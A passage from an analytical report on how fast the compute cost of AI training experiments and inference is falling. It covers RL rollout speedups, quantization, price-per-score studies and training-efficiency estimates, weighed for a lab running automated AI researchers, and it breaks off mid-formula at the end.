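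Faster token generation doesn't shorten every part of a rollout. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop computers, rollouts include the time applications take to load and respond, and some last more than 40 minutes. Agents also process a lot of input. In Reflection's run, the server could reuse more than 94% of the input from its cache, but for much of the run the uncached input still contained more tokens than the model generated.

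Reusing cached history is also harder in reinforcement learning than for an automated researcher, because the cache is valid only for the parameters that produced it. When the parameters change during one of Reflection's rollouts, the server reprocesses the whole history after the model finishes its turn.

### What cheaper rollouts save

If rollouts account for a share *r* of an experiment's cost and become *s* times cheaper, the whole experiment becomes cheaper by a factor of

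*1 / ((1 − r) + r/s)*

Suppose an experiment uses 100 units of compute, 80 of them for rollouts. If rollouts come to need a quarter as much compute, they use 20 units, and everything else still uses 20. The total falls from 100 to 40, a 2.5-fold reduction. A pretraining experiment with no rollouts uses as much compute as before.

Making rollouts four times cheaper again has less effect. They now make up half the cost, so the total falls only from 40 to 25, a factor of 1.6. Even free rollouts would leave a cost of 20, so the experiment can never become more than five times cheaper than it was originally. A laboratory can keep the rollout share high by making its rollouts longer, but it is then running a different, more expensive experiment.

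Suppose the hypothetical laboratory divides its 80 experiment units equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning with an 80% rollout share. Inference then becomes four times more efficient and nothing else changes. The reinforcement-learning experiments now use 16 units instead of 40, while the pretraining experiments still use 40. The same experiments therefore use 56 units in total, so the laboratory can run about 1.4 times as many. It also has four times as many researchers, so the number of researchers per experiment rises by a factor of 2.8. If all its experiments were reinforcement learning, the factor would be only 1.6.

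The mix is uncertain and probably differs between laboratories. For its final model, Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that during the development of the speech model Moshi, pretraining was the only phase with runs of more than five GPU-years, and no fine-tuning run took more than one GPU-month.

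### Speculative and quantized rollouts

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, suits reinforcement learning because it leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested it at Nvidia on two 8-billion-parameter models, one that could already reason and one that had only been through pretraining. These are the average times per step:

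| | Rollouts, ordinary | Rollouts, speculative | Whole step, ordinary | Whole step, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 133.6 s | 87.0 s | 185.3 s | 137.4 s |
| Pretrained model | 100.0 s | 56.6 s | 151.2 s | 107.5 s |

Speculative decoding made rollouts 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast in the two runs, but the whole training step became only 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast. In both runs, about 49 seconds of the step went to updating the model and recalculating token probabilities, which speculative decoding doesn't speed up. The models' accuracy on competition mathematics rose in the same way with and without it.

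The speedup depends heavily on the draft. When Iso and colleagues drafted by copying earlier text, rollouts took longer than with ordinary generation. Drafting five tokens at a time instead of three also slowed the reasoning model. A draft model trained on general chat sped up the reasoning model's rollouts by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.53 for one trained on answers to the same mathematics problems. *EfficientRollout* (2026) also found that some speculative methods gave little gain or were slower than ordinary generation. One reason, according to *BubbleSpec* (2026), is that rollouts usually run in large batches, where the overhead of drafting is harder to recover.

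In a system that generates and trains at the same time, Iso and colleagues found a smaller speedup of 1.24 times, because much of the rollout time already overlapped with training. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that in large training runs, rollouts were about twice as fast and the whole process was 1.7 times as fast. By the formula above, this implies a rollout share of about 82%. The developers kept training the draft model during the run so that it followed the changes in the main model.

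To quantize rollouts, the laboratory keeps the main model at 16 bits and generates rollouts with a low-precision copy, which it remakes after each update. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FP8, an 8-bit number format. Rollouts became 10–20% faster for a standard model with 8 billion parameters and 30–50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The larger model gained more partly because its low-precision copy left memory for more simultaneous requests. If rollouts take 80% of an experiment's time, these gains would make the whole experiment about 8–15% faster for the standard model and 23–36% faster for the mixture-of-experts model.

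### When the rollout model differs from the model in training

Quantization creates a problem in reinforcement learning that doesn't arise in ordinary use. The update assumes that the model being trained generated the rollouts, but they come from a quantized copy that gives slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. *AIS* (2026) describes this divergence as the root cause of the mismatch between rollouts and training.

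Suppose the quantized copy gives a token a probability of 0.3, while the original gives it 0.2. The token then appears in the rollouts 1.5 times as often as the update assumes and has too much influence. A correction called importance sampling multiplies the token's contribution by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the copy had given it only 0.05, the factor would be 4, and a few such tokens could distort the update. Qiu and colleagues therefore capped the factor at 2. With this correction, the 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well from 8-bit rollouts as from 16-bit ones, whereas accuracy was noticeably lower without it.

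The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models because a small numerical difference can change which experts process a token. Even at 16 bits, the inference and training software sometimes choose different experts. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving the router, which chooses the experts, at 16 bits. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and *Beam Model Technical Report* both describe another solution, which is to record the router's choices during the rollout and reuse them in training.

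Using 8 bits for both rollouts and updates narrows the mismatch, but it can cause a different failure. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw models produce more and more garbled text, typically after about 100 updates. To keep updates small, reinforcement learning usually stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Rounding errors made some tokens in garbled answers appear to have passed this limit when they had not, so the training software stopped penalising them. Chen and colleagues solved this by adjusting the limits every 20 steps using a 16-bit calculation. In tests on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was comparable to that of 16-bit training, and throughput was up to 1.5 times as high.

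Low-precision training doesn't work everywhere yet. *CaPtain* (2026), which trains models to write code that controls robots, cut a round of reinforcement learning from 1,812 to 1,246 seconds. After that, updating the model was the bottleneck, so faster rollouts could no longer help much. The developers tried 8-bit training but rejected it because it changed the token probabilities too much.

### Methods that make both uses cheaper

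Changes to a model's architecture can reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers and to train experimental models. Mixture-of-experts is the best-known example. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Arithmetic in both training and inference depends on the 23.4 billion, but all 501 billion must be held in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, that takes about 500 gigabytes, more than six H100 GPUs provide.

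How the gain divides between training and inference depends on the design. In *It's All Training*, a mixture-of-experts model reached the same training error as a standard model after about 32% as many tokens. It used 1.05 billion parameters per token, compared with 594 million for the standard model. Training to that error therefore took about 57% as much arithmetic, but generating each token took about 1.8 times as much. A model that used fewer parameters per token could save arithmetic in both training and inference, though it might need to train on more text.

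Sparse attention lets each token use only part of the text before it. In five of every six layers in Beam, each token attends to at most 512 tokens, and in the sixth it attends to the full history. An agent with 119,000 tokens of history therefore needs about 17% of the attention cache it would need if every layer stored the full history. Pretraining benefits much less because Reflection used sequences of 16,384 tokens, and attention is a fairly small part of the work at that length. A rough calculation from Beam's dimensions suggests that sparse attention saves at most about 14% of the arithmetic in pretraining.

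Low-precision training speeds up both pretraining and reinforcement learning updates. Chen and colleagues note that DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model in FP8. Training at this precision also prepares a model for 8-bit inference, since its parameters have already adapted to the rounding. As with quantization, however, a laboratory can gain the speedup from moving from 16 bits to 8 only once.

### Methods that mainly make training cheaper

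An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. A better optimizer lets the model reach the same quality in fewer updates, but it is not used after training. In reinforcement learning, fewer updates also mean fewer rollouts, so a better optimizer can reduce the compute needed for the whole experiment. Reflection trained Beam with AdamC, a recent variant of the widely used Adam optimizer that changes how it shrinks the parameters over time. Beam reached the error Reflection had predicted from smaller models, but this result depends on the whole training method, not only the optimizer.

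Epoch AI argues that better data probably accounts for most of the recent progress in training efficiency, but considers the evidence uncertain. *It's All Training* compares three identical 600-million-parameter models trained on different data with the same amount of compute. The model trained on synthetic data scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones than the models trained on an encyclopedia or educational documents. The comparison excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic data. Across the whole project, generating data took about twice as much compute as training. Synthetic data is generated through inference, so this is one way more efficient inference can make training more efficient.

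Filtering existing text needs much less generation, but it can remove material worth keeping. Reflection found that standard filters for web text would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its selected mathematics, code and science pages, so it used separate filters for each subject.

Reinforcement learning has its own form of data selection. Gholipour and colleagues describe GRESO, a method that uses past results to skip tasks on which every attempt is likely to get the same score. It needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts and made training twice as fast. Only 12 of the 80 methods in their survey have published figures for both how much faster the rollouts run and how much rollout work learning requires, so the published speedups are hard to combine into one figure for the cost of an experiment.

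Carrying settings over from small models reduces the number of large experiments a laboratory needs. Reflection tested each change to pretraining on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It calculated how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same error and divided this by the compute the new method used, so a result of 1.2 means the old method would have needed 20% more. Reflection treated differences below 5% as noise.

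With the same number of training tokens per parameter, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. A test with 6 billion active parameters takes about a fifteenth as much compute as one at Beam's full size, and a test with 500 million takes less than a two-thousandth. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than 500 million. It also used small models to fit formulas for important settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In its formula, the learning rate doubles when the batch is four times as large and falls by about 20% when the amount of training text doubles.

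Small experiments can miss or greatly understate improvements that grow with scale. Epoch AI cites tests in which a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Better training methods can also indirectly reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher, for example when better data makes a smaller model good enough for the work. The table leaves out this indirect effect and shows only which uses of compute each method reduces directly.

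| Method | Running researchers | Reinforcement-learning experiments | Pretraining experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing a trained model | Lower | Lower for rollouts, with a correction | No change |
| Speculative decoding | Lower, mainly in small batches | Lower for rollouts | No change |
| Reusing stored history | Lower | Lower for rollouts, until the parameters change | No change |
| Distillation | Lower | Lower if a smaller model is suitable | Sometimes lower, if a teacher already exists |
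| Mixture-of-experts | Lower in some designs | Lower in some designs | Lower |
| Sparse attention | Lower, mainly with long histories | Lower, mainly with long rollouts | Slightly lower |
| Low-precision training | Lower if the model also runs at that precision | Lower if training remains stable | Lower |
| Better optimizers | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Selecting pretraining data | No change | No change | Lower |
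| Skipping uninformative tasks | No change | Lower | No change |
| Carrying settings over from small models | No change | Lower if the settings transfer | Lower |

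## How fast running a model has become cheaper: prices and benchmark scores

Tests of distillation, quantization and faster serving usually measure one method at a time. Developers combine many methods, and they often replace an older model with a newer, smaller one that does the same work. The prices companies charge for access to their models reflect all of these changes, and most estimates of how fast inference has become cheaper start from those prices.

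### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Developers rarely change a model's price after its release, so a single model's price history is of little use for measuring how fast prices fall. Researchers choose a score on a benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They find the cheapest model that reaches this score at each date, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the lowest price over time. The slope gives the annual rate of decline. If the lowest price falls from $10 to $2 in the first year and to 40 cents in the second, it is falling fivefold a year.

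Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI used this method in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, they tracked the price per token at equal performance from April 2023 to March 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that they found prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. At those rates, the price halves about every four months at the slowest and about every five weeks at the fastest.

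Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the study doesn't account for reasoning models, whose long answers can cost more in total even when the price per token is lower.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) and Luke Emberson measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens used. Since 2023, it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a faster decline for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). In its most striking example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna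 reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level may charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from falling profit margins. A laboratory that uses its own model to do research never pays this premium, so it would not benefit when the premium disappears.

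The method also assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the study, notes that real users don't, so they save less. A laboratory can switch more easily than most users, but one that runs only its own models doesn't benefit from a competitor's cheaper model until it develops something similar.

### Removing competition and cheaper chips

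Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) tried to separate the effect of better software from the other causes of falling prices. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists their prices. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

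They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

*log(benchmark price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time*

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Including it adjusts for quality, so *c* measures how fast the price changes among models with the same score. With natural logarithms and time in years, a *c* of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

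For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. This suits a buyer who always looks for the best deal, but it tends to make the estimated decline steeper, because later models are compared with more earlier ones to decide whether they stay in the sample. The table gives their estimates of the annual fall in price, with 90% intervals.

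| | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, open and closed | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) |
| The same, after removing cheaper chips | 3.22-fold (1.54–6.75) | 3.28-fold (1.36–7.89) |
| All open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips | 0.85-fold (0.43–1.70) | 1.86-fold (0.96–3.61) |

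The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company with GPUs can sell access to it. Competition should therefore keep the price close to the cost of running the model. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to shrinking profit margins. That difference is a factor of only 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 a year on the AIME test.

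They assumed that better hardware cuts the cost of a fixed amount of computation by 30% a year. A job that costs $1 today would then cost 70 cents next year with the same software, a 1.43-fold fall (1/0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives the 3.22-fold annual fall they attribute to software. The title of the source they cite, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, implies a slightly smaller correction. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, hardware cuts the cost 1.3-fold, and software accounts for about 3.5-fold.

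At 3.22-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed amount of work halves every seven months. The interval around that rate gives halving times from about four months to nineteen. It is too narrow, because Gundlach and colleagues divided both ends by the same 1.43, which leaves out any uncertainty about chips. The estimate also rests on only 35 price observations.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the choice of models. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-corrected price on GPQA Diamond rose slightly, although the interval is also consistent with a fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different aims, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. A laboratory choosing a model for its automated researchers would probably behave more like the buyer in the first three rows.

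They also compare their result with an energy study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it works out to about 1.8-fold a year, near the lower end of their own interval.

### Which benchmark, and how developers train for it

The rate of decline also depends on the difficulty of the work. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to an automated researcher's work, they had only 13 observations of best-value models. After correcting for hardware, they estimate a 3.3-fold decline a year, with an interval from 0.5 to 22.5, so the price of this work may have risen.

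Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. A cheap model trained on the benchmark's questions, or on many similar ones, will match an expensive model on that benchmark but do worse on other work. The price of reaching a given score then falls faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

Zhu looked for signs that test questions had leaked. The study combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, using ten of the benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. It estimates how list prices per token changed for models of equal capability. On six of the nine linking benchmarks that Zhu could test, models from some years scored higher or lower than their overall capability would predict. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between generations of models.

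Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models. But under two of Zhu's three methods of handling measurement error, it greatly reduced the estimated yearly fall in price, from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold with one method and from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold with the other. The calculation multiplies the rise in capability by the amount buyers pay for each additional unit of capability, and removing the benchmarks roughly halved the estimate of that amount. Under the third method, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimated fall in price went from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold a year, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a real difference.

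Many of the cheapest small models were distilled from larger ones, and Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also suspects that distillation cannot produce a capable general agent below some number of parameters, in which case the decline in prices would eventually slow.

The price of a student model doesn't show what its teacher cost. For a new ability, the laboratory must first train a large model and run it at full cost, so the savings come later. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than is usual for its size, which makes it cheaper to run for its ability but uses more training compute. Distillation and longer training both count towards the 3.22-fold figure, because Gundlach and colleagues include every technical improvement other than hardware. Both methods increase inference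 efficiency, but part of the gain comes from training compute that the laboratory could have used for experiments.

### Price per token and price per task

Suppose the price of tokens falls tenfold, but an agent using the new model needs five times as many tokens for each task:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 2 million | 10 million |
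| Cost per task | $20 | $10 |
| Tasks for $1,000 | 50 | 100 |

If both models do the task equally well, the laboratory gets twice as much work for its money, not ten times as much. If chip prices also fell by a factor of 1.43 during that period, inference efficiency improved only about 1.4-fold.

The calculation is different if the new model uses the extra tokens for a harder task. If it could still do the old task with 2 million tokens, for $2, then the old task has become ten times cheaper, and the $10 pays for work the old model couldn't do. To measure efficiency, a researcher needs to know how many tokens each model uses for the same task at the same quality.

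The number of tokens a model needs for a task can also fall. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell roughly threefold, so each token of the newer model must have cost nearly three times as much. A study of token prices alone would have found only that increase.

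An agent's bill also combines several prices that can change separately. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's token use and spending at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, stored history that the server could reuse made up about 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. If the price of output alone fell tenfold, this agent's bill would fall by only about half. Zhu's token price assumes three input tokens for every output token, which poorly matches such an agent's use.

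Zhu's main result is that, for models of equal capability, the price per token fell 1.7-fold a year from January 2025 to July 2026, far slower than the 13-fold decline in Roodman's study. Zhu averages over all models on sale, while Roodman follows the cheapest. That difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. Part of the remaining difference may come from newer models needing fewer tokens per question, as in the FrontierMath example. Among 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu also found that the price fell about 7-fold a year when all models counted equally and about 22-fold when the most used models counted for more.

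Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the period it covers. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, because inexpensive new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data then. From January to July 2026, the price didn't fall. Starting the series one month later lowers the annual rate of decline from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold, and Zhu cautions against using the rate to forecast later prices.

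Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task. One version of the calculation gives a fall and two give a rise, but all the intervals include the possibility of no change. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The main obstacle is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for their level in Roodman's study. Zhu's result therefore neither contradicts nor independently supports the 13-fold figure.

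### Whether automated researchers become cheaper too

All these rates are for a fixed level of performance, but a laboratory may want to run its automated researchers on its newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold over the same period. The best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

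The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts of AI agents neglect this cost. Over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Compute per task would have grown 400-million-fold if every token used all the parameters, but it grew less because many recent models use only some of them for each token. Over the same period, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours.

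Ord also expects the burden to last. In charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times as much inference raised the AIME competition score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Ord concludes that further progress will depend heavily on using more inference for each answer. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

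Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also doubts the comparison with reinforcement learning, because it relies on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis and because training methods have probably improved since.

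Both positions fit the data, since Ord tracks the newest models and Epoch AI tracks a fixed level of ability. The number of automated researchers then depends on how much of the work needs the newest model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that for the longest tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, the models cost about 3% as much as a human, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer. So the cost of a task rises roughly in line with the human work it replaces. A laboratory that always gave its newest model the longest tasks it could manage would get about the same number of hours of human work per dollar from each generation, although the work would be harder.

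At recent prices, a laboratory could save a lot by using the newest model only where it has to. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model, about 150 times less. These costs are per attempt and are not adjusted for quality. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost. That could be enough for writing routine code, but the missing 10% may include the judgment needed to choose a good experiment. The same article reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a general test, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its token prices by 75%.

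Chan and colleagues expect that, once AI research is fully automated, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce by 100 over months or years. At 13-fold a year, this would take less than two years, but that rate includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower margins. At 3.22-fold a year on a fixed stock of chips, it would take almost four years, with an interval from 2.4 to almost 11. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. All these times assume that the quality of the automated researchers stays the same. If the laboratory moved them all to each new model, and each model needed more compute per task than the last, their number would grow more slowly or fall.

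## How fast training has become cheaper, and whether inference is ahead

Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.22-fold annual fall to better software, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Whether either rate leaves a laboratory short of experiments depends on how fast training efficiency rises over the same period. Training runs have no list prices, and many developers don't disclose how much compute a run took, so researchers estimate the growth in training efficiency from incomplete records or their own experiments.

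### Estimates from published models

An estimate based on existing models requires each model's training compute, release date, and some measure of its capability.

The most widely used estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's error at predicting text depends on its number of parameters, the amount of text it trained on, and the date, which stands in for better software. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.4. Epoch AI, where Ho works, rounds the rate to 3-fold and gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated with updated data. Both versions of the estimate are dated, because they cover the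 years before reasoning models.

A simpler method works like the price studies, with training compute in place of price. Aaron Scher (2025) used it and got a median of 16-fold a year. After weighing other evidence he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In December 2025 Ho and another group of colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single capability index. Their main method gave 6-fold a year, with intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models, and two alternative methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model and got about 3-fold, with an interval from 2 to 40. (Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3-fold, but the rate Tadepalli quotes from the same paper works out to 3.6-fold.)

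These estimates rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or roughly 244 million-fold, a year. That rate is implausible, but estimates that look more reasonable can also be wrong because they are based on so few models.

The statistical models need fewer matching pairs but make stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

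Most of the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining), because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Those models write much longer answers, so the innovation that raised training efficiency may also have made some work more expensive to run.

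Two other problems probably make the estimates too high. Developers can train for the benchmarks, which is also a problem in the price studies. And when a small model learns from a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. This makes the small model look very efficient, although a laboratory without a larger model to learn from couldn't reproduce it with that amount of compute.

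Ho's own best guess in 2026 is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from one day to the next. As a check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, in the lower part of his range.

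Ho also notes that a 10-fold gain each year looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the second would be about a million times as efficient as the first. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. He proposes two explanations. Training data may have improved, and some improvements may save more compute the larger the model is, so that part of the measured progress comes from building larger models.

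### Retraining old models

Experiments can give some idea of what an old method would have achieved with a modern budget, which historical records can't show. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs on the same web text and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The old design was an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They compared it with a modern Transformer and with a "retro" Transformer from which they had removed four later improvements. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

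They also tested individual improvements on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the model rescales its intermediate results. Replacing an older optimizer with a modern one gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

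These gains overlapped heavily. If the separate gains from the four later improvements multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare removing one improvement at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an actual Model T because its other parts were built for a different engine, which would make the modern engine look more valuable than it was.

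The four later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, but the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved a larger proportion as the models grew. Some of a model's error is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. In the fitted curves, ten times as much compute reduced the avoidable error by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. At the compute levels typical of 2017, it was about 77 times as efficient according to the curves.

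A second gain also grew with scale, though the researchers calculated it from published formulas rather than measuring it. In 2020 OpenAI published a widely used recipe for putting most of any additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The correction hardly matters for small models, but it cuts the compute needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 3.7.

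Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget of that typical 2023 model, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The gain averages 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.23-fold in an earlier version of the paper, and is somewhat below the rate Ho and colleagues found for the same years. The total excludes gains from better data because the researchers considered the published estimates of them too uncertain.

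Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate depends on the extrapolated curve holding over another five orders of magnitude. The researchers tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope, since few people have tried to scale one up.

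*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says it has been conclusively shown that past progress favoured large models. That seems too strong for a result that depends on such a long extrapolation. Ho finds the result suggestive but points out that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

### What small experiments gain

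If the result holds even roughly, training efficiency doesn't improve at a single rate, because the rate depends on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. That is 1.3-fold a year, slightly slower than the 32-fold improvement in a decade that they attribute to hardware.

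A laboratory's experiments are usually much larger than that. Reflection, for example, learned little from models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A straight line on logarithmic axes between the estimates for 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a gain of about 370-fold for such a run, or 1.7-fold a year. This is only an interpolation, but it suggests that training efficiency has improved noticeably more slowly for fairly small experiments than for the largest training runs.

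The rate also depends on the baseline. If a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, is compared with an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because larger models gain more from the switch to Transformers. The same models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so against that baseline their efficiency doesn't grow. A laboratory today already uses Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, so if it keeps its experiments at a fixed size, it can't gain any more from either innovation, however fast efficiency rose in the past.

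*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out the difference with a pair of simple models. The usual one is

*capability = quality of algorithms × training compute*

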